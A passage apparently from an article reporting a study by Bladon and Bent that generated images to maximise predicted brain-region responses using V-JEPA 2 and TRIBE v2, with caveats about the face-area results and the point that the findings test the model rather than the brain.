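The most surprising pictures were for the middle temporal area, which responds to motion. The program could make only still images, yet all five attempts produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. This fits earlier findings that still photographs of moving things activate this area in people. The results for other regions were less clear. The pictures for an area that responds to places contained parallel lines but no recognisable scenes. The picture for the visual area V3 produced a stronger predicted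 response in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179).

The pictures for the face area also need caution. Their fourfold advantage over a natural face is based on a comparison with a single photograph. The picture with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like. In the published grid, Bladon and Bent also replaced one of the five pictures with the clearest face their procedure had produced.

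All of this tests the model, not the brain. V-JEPA 2 learned its features from video, without any brain recordings, and TRIBE v2 learned which features go with which brain region. The face-like pictures show that V-JEPA 2 has features for faces and that TRIBE v2 assigns them to a plausible region. Fitting the same model to shuffled recordings would show how much of each picture depends on the brain data. To support claims about the cortex, Bladon and Bent suggest showing the pictures to people or comparing them with fMRI recordings not used to train the model.
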